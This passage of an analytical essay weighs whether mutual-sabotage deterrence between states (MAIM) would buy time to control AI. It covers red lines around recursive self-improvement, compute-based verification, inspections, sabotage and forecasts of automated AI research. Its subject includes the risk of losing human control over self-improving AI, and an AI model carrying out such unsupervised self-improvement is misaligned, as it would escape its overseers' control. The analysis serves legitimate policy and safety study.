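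MAIM lowers the total only if *d* × (*N* − *L*) is greater than *E*. In the example, *L* has to fall below 30 percent. Delaney estimates that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI by six months or more. He multiplies a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it would then act effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. If *d* is 25 percent, *L* has to fall below 20 percent, half the risk in a race, so a delay that helped only a little would not be worth the danger. But the total leaves out the danger of domination, so a government that feared a rival's victory might still want a standoff that did nothing for control.

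### Whether rivals would notice a recursion in time

A standoff holds only if states can tell when a rival has crossed a red line. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis argues that fully automated AI research is a poor red line because it comes so late. He reports that some people think AI that automates its own improvement could advance too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja interpret "too quickly" as days or weeks, and reply that most projections are of months to years. Abecassis thinks the red line leaves little margin for error even if they are right, because it is a very short step from an acceptable use of AI, such as writing software autonomously, to a decisive strategic advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal.

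Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. But a state that needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line cannot make a convincing threat before it has them. Abecassis suggests that the state could threaten something else, such as assets unrelated to AI. He calls such a threat unprecedented, and it would increase *E*.

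Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. The example shows that a state can be vague about its response, but everybody would notice a blackout immediately. AI takes over research gradually, so a rival may not know whether anything has happened that calls for a response.

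A 2026 assessment of Anthropic supports Abecassis on this point. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the independent evaluation group METR deep access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A foreign intelligence service that stole the redacted material would still have to interpret it.

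METR's best guess was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50 percent, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power for experiments. Analysts who can discuss the question openly therefore disagree on whether AI caused most of the speedup. Rival governments would have to settle a similar question before deciding on an attack.

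More time would help a rival only if the signs of an intelligence explosion became clearer as it passed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses a common model of what happens after AI takes over software research while the supply of chips stays fixed. The outcome depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If *r* is above 1, each improvement boosts the AIs' research ability more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and progress explodes. If *r* is below 1, progress fizzles out. In Davidson's illustration, which uses invented numbers, the explosive curves shoot upward within five to eight months. It shows how a recursion could take months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, and still give little warning, because a rival might spend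 much of that time unsure whether progress would explode or fizzle out.

### Algorithms, chips and hidden projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes computing power is a good guide to what an AI project can do. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the dominant factor in AI performance, citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that goes into a model and its benchmark scores. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, and they expect satellites to find undeclared datacenters easily.

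In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models set new performance records, and Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that AI could further speed up this progress by doing more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June, a tenth of the figure it had earlier treated as a starting point.

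This makes a rival's chip count a less reliable sign of danger. If better methods triple the efficiency of training, a datacenter a third as large can produce the same model. Inspectors then have to watch more and smaller sites, and any fixed limit on computing power becomes looser every year. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Another participant concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models but perhaps not the strongest. Nesov estimated that a developer with the new methods would still need about 10²⁶ operations to match Claude Fable 5.0, one of the company's top models.

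A recursion also needs far more than one training run, because its owner has to run thousands of AI researchers and test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI multiplied the research labor by ten and computing power stayed the same, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. A state in a hurry would still want a very large datacenter. Rivals could see the datacenter, but they could not easily tell from outside whether its chips were running a recursion or serving customers.

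Algorithmic progress thus strengthens the case for relying on inspections rather than satellites. Abecassis's earlier red lines, at chips and computing power, are easier for outsiders to observe than research. Better algorithms would not make chip factories harder to detect, but states would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power to get the same protection.

### Delaying a rival or stopping it

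Abecassis doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined state. Developers watch their training runs closely, and if an attacker corrupts one, they can go back to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises on superintelligence, he has often seen the American and Chinese players sabotage each other's projects while both continued at a reduced speed. He has not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or missile strikes halt AI development in these exercises, though he admits that the sample is small.

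Hendrycks and Khoja think states can do more damage than this. They say the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A state that wanted to protect itself would have to spend heavily on defenses, leaving less for research.

If sabotage can only delay a project, deterrence has a serious problem, because a state might accept a delay for the chance of dominating the world. This is less of a problem for the claim that MAIM buys time, which requires only a delay, though the kind of delay matters. In Abecassis's exercises, the two sides kept racing while under attack. Each had reason to hide its work and to spend any spare effort on repairs and defenses, and neither had become more willing to stop for safety tests. A slower race like this might leave the risk of losing control as high as before. The argument that MAIM buys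 time therefore needs a standoff in which states stop trying to win, which is harder to achieve than slowing them down.

### What states would do with the time

A threat of sabotage does not fund research on control or oblige anyone to show that control has improved before the threat ends. Competition would continue below the red line, and *Superintelligence Strategy* encourages it in its section on competitiveness. States and companies could use a standoff to buy chips, improve algorithms and expand AI research that people still direct. A recursion that began after such a period would start with more chips and better algorithms. It might then move faster, in which case the delay could make control harder.

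AI companies discussed a similar difficulty in late 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports Anthropic's worries that developers would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A red line drawn only at a recursion could likewise push developers toward whatever work was still permitted.

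Pachocki's proposal would make the end of a pause depend on progress on control, which MAIM does not do. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. Under MAIM, the threats end when rivals no longer feel endangered. Rivals might feel safe because they had caught up or negotiated a share of the benefits, even if they knew no more about control than before. States could add safety milestones to their demands, but they would first have to agree on what counts as evidence of control.

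The best argument that a standoff makes control more likely is that developers would lose less by being cautious. A developer in a race may lose its lead if it spends three months on tests or discards a model that behaves suspiciously, but it loses less if its rivals cannot start a recursion either. The risk of losing control could therefore fall without a research breakthrough, if developers used the methods they already had and stopped when something went wrong.

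Deterrence may also lead to verification. Hendrycks and Khoja say that governments will not rush to set up inspections without a strong cause, and that a standoff would give them one. Delaney agrees that both countries would want reliable verification in a standoff, because without it each would be tempted to break out before the other did. Inspectors already checking for a recursion could also check that a project was testing its models and keeping people in charge, but states would have to ask about safety as well as capabilities. This is the most direct way a standoff could prepare for the supervised recursion that MAIM's proponents hope will follow it.

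Developers could also adopt such measures voluntarily, without the threat of sabotage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI, and according to Nesov the company has postponed one large training run until January 2027. These steps avoid the risk of escalation, but they do not bind a rival that refuses to join. The fair comparison for MAIM may therefore be a race that some developers are already trying to slow, where the risk of losing control is somewhat lower than in an unrestrained race.

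### How near a recursion is

The time available for any of this looks short. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Neither company has started a recursion as *Superintelligence Strategy* defines it, since people still choose the direction of the work. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company is making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

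Some forecasters expect one sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Before this update, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave only even odds of such AI arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They changed their forecast mainly because of METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic, so it would be less secure if Tadepalli is right that little of that acceleration comes from AI.

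Other data are also hard to interpret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The models' measured capabilities have not accelerated to the same degree, and Radar Digital reports that researchers disagree about why.

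If the forecast for 2027 is roughly right, governments have about a year to agree on red lines and learn to inspect each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on continuing talks to clarify vague threats, and those talks would be slow. The standoff is therefore less likely to hold if recursion comes soon.

It also makes a standoff more valuable if it holds, because methods for controlling superintelligence are not ready. Kaplan writes that "given our uncertainties about alignment", developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. OpenAI says that whether to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on its ability to preserve human control. These companies have a commercial interest in building more capable AI, which makes their doubts about control somewhat more credible. Extra time could lower the risk considerably because there is so much left to learn, though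 six months might not be enough. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the shorter research tasks in seven months, and a ban only on recursive self-improvement would allow that trend to continue.

More capable AIs might help people make better use of the time during a standoff. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. If so, the best time for a standoff might be just before a recursion, when people could direct very capable AIs to work on control. Abecassis's red lines would give rivals more warning, but they would stop development before such assistants existed. How much help with control would be lost depends on whether skill at AI research carries over to alignment. Even within ordinary research, OpenAI's agents are uneven, succeeding at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those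 that involved writing the code that runs finished models.
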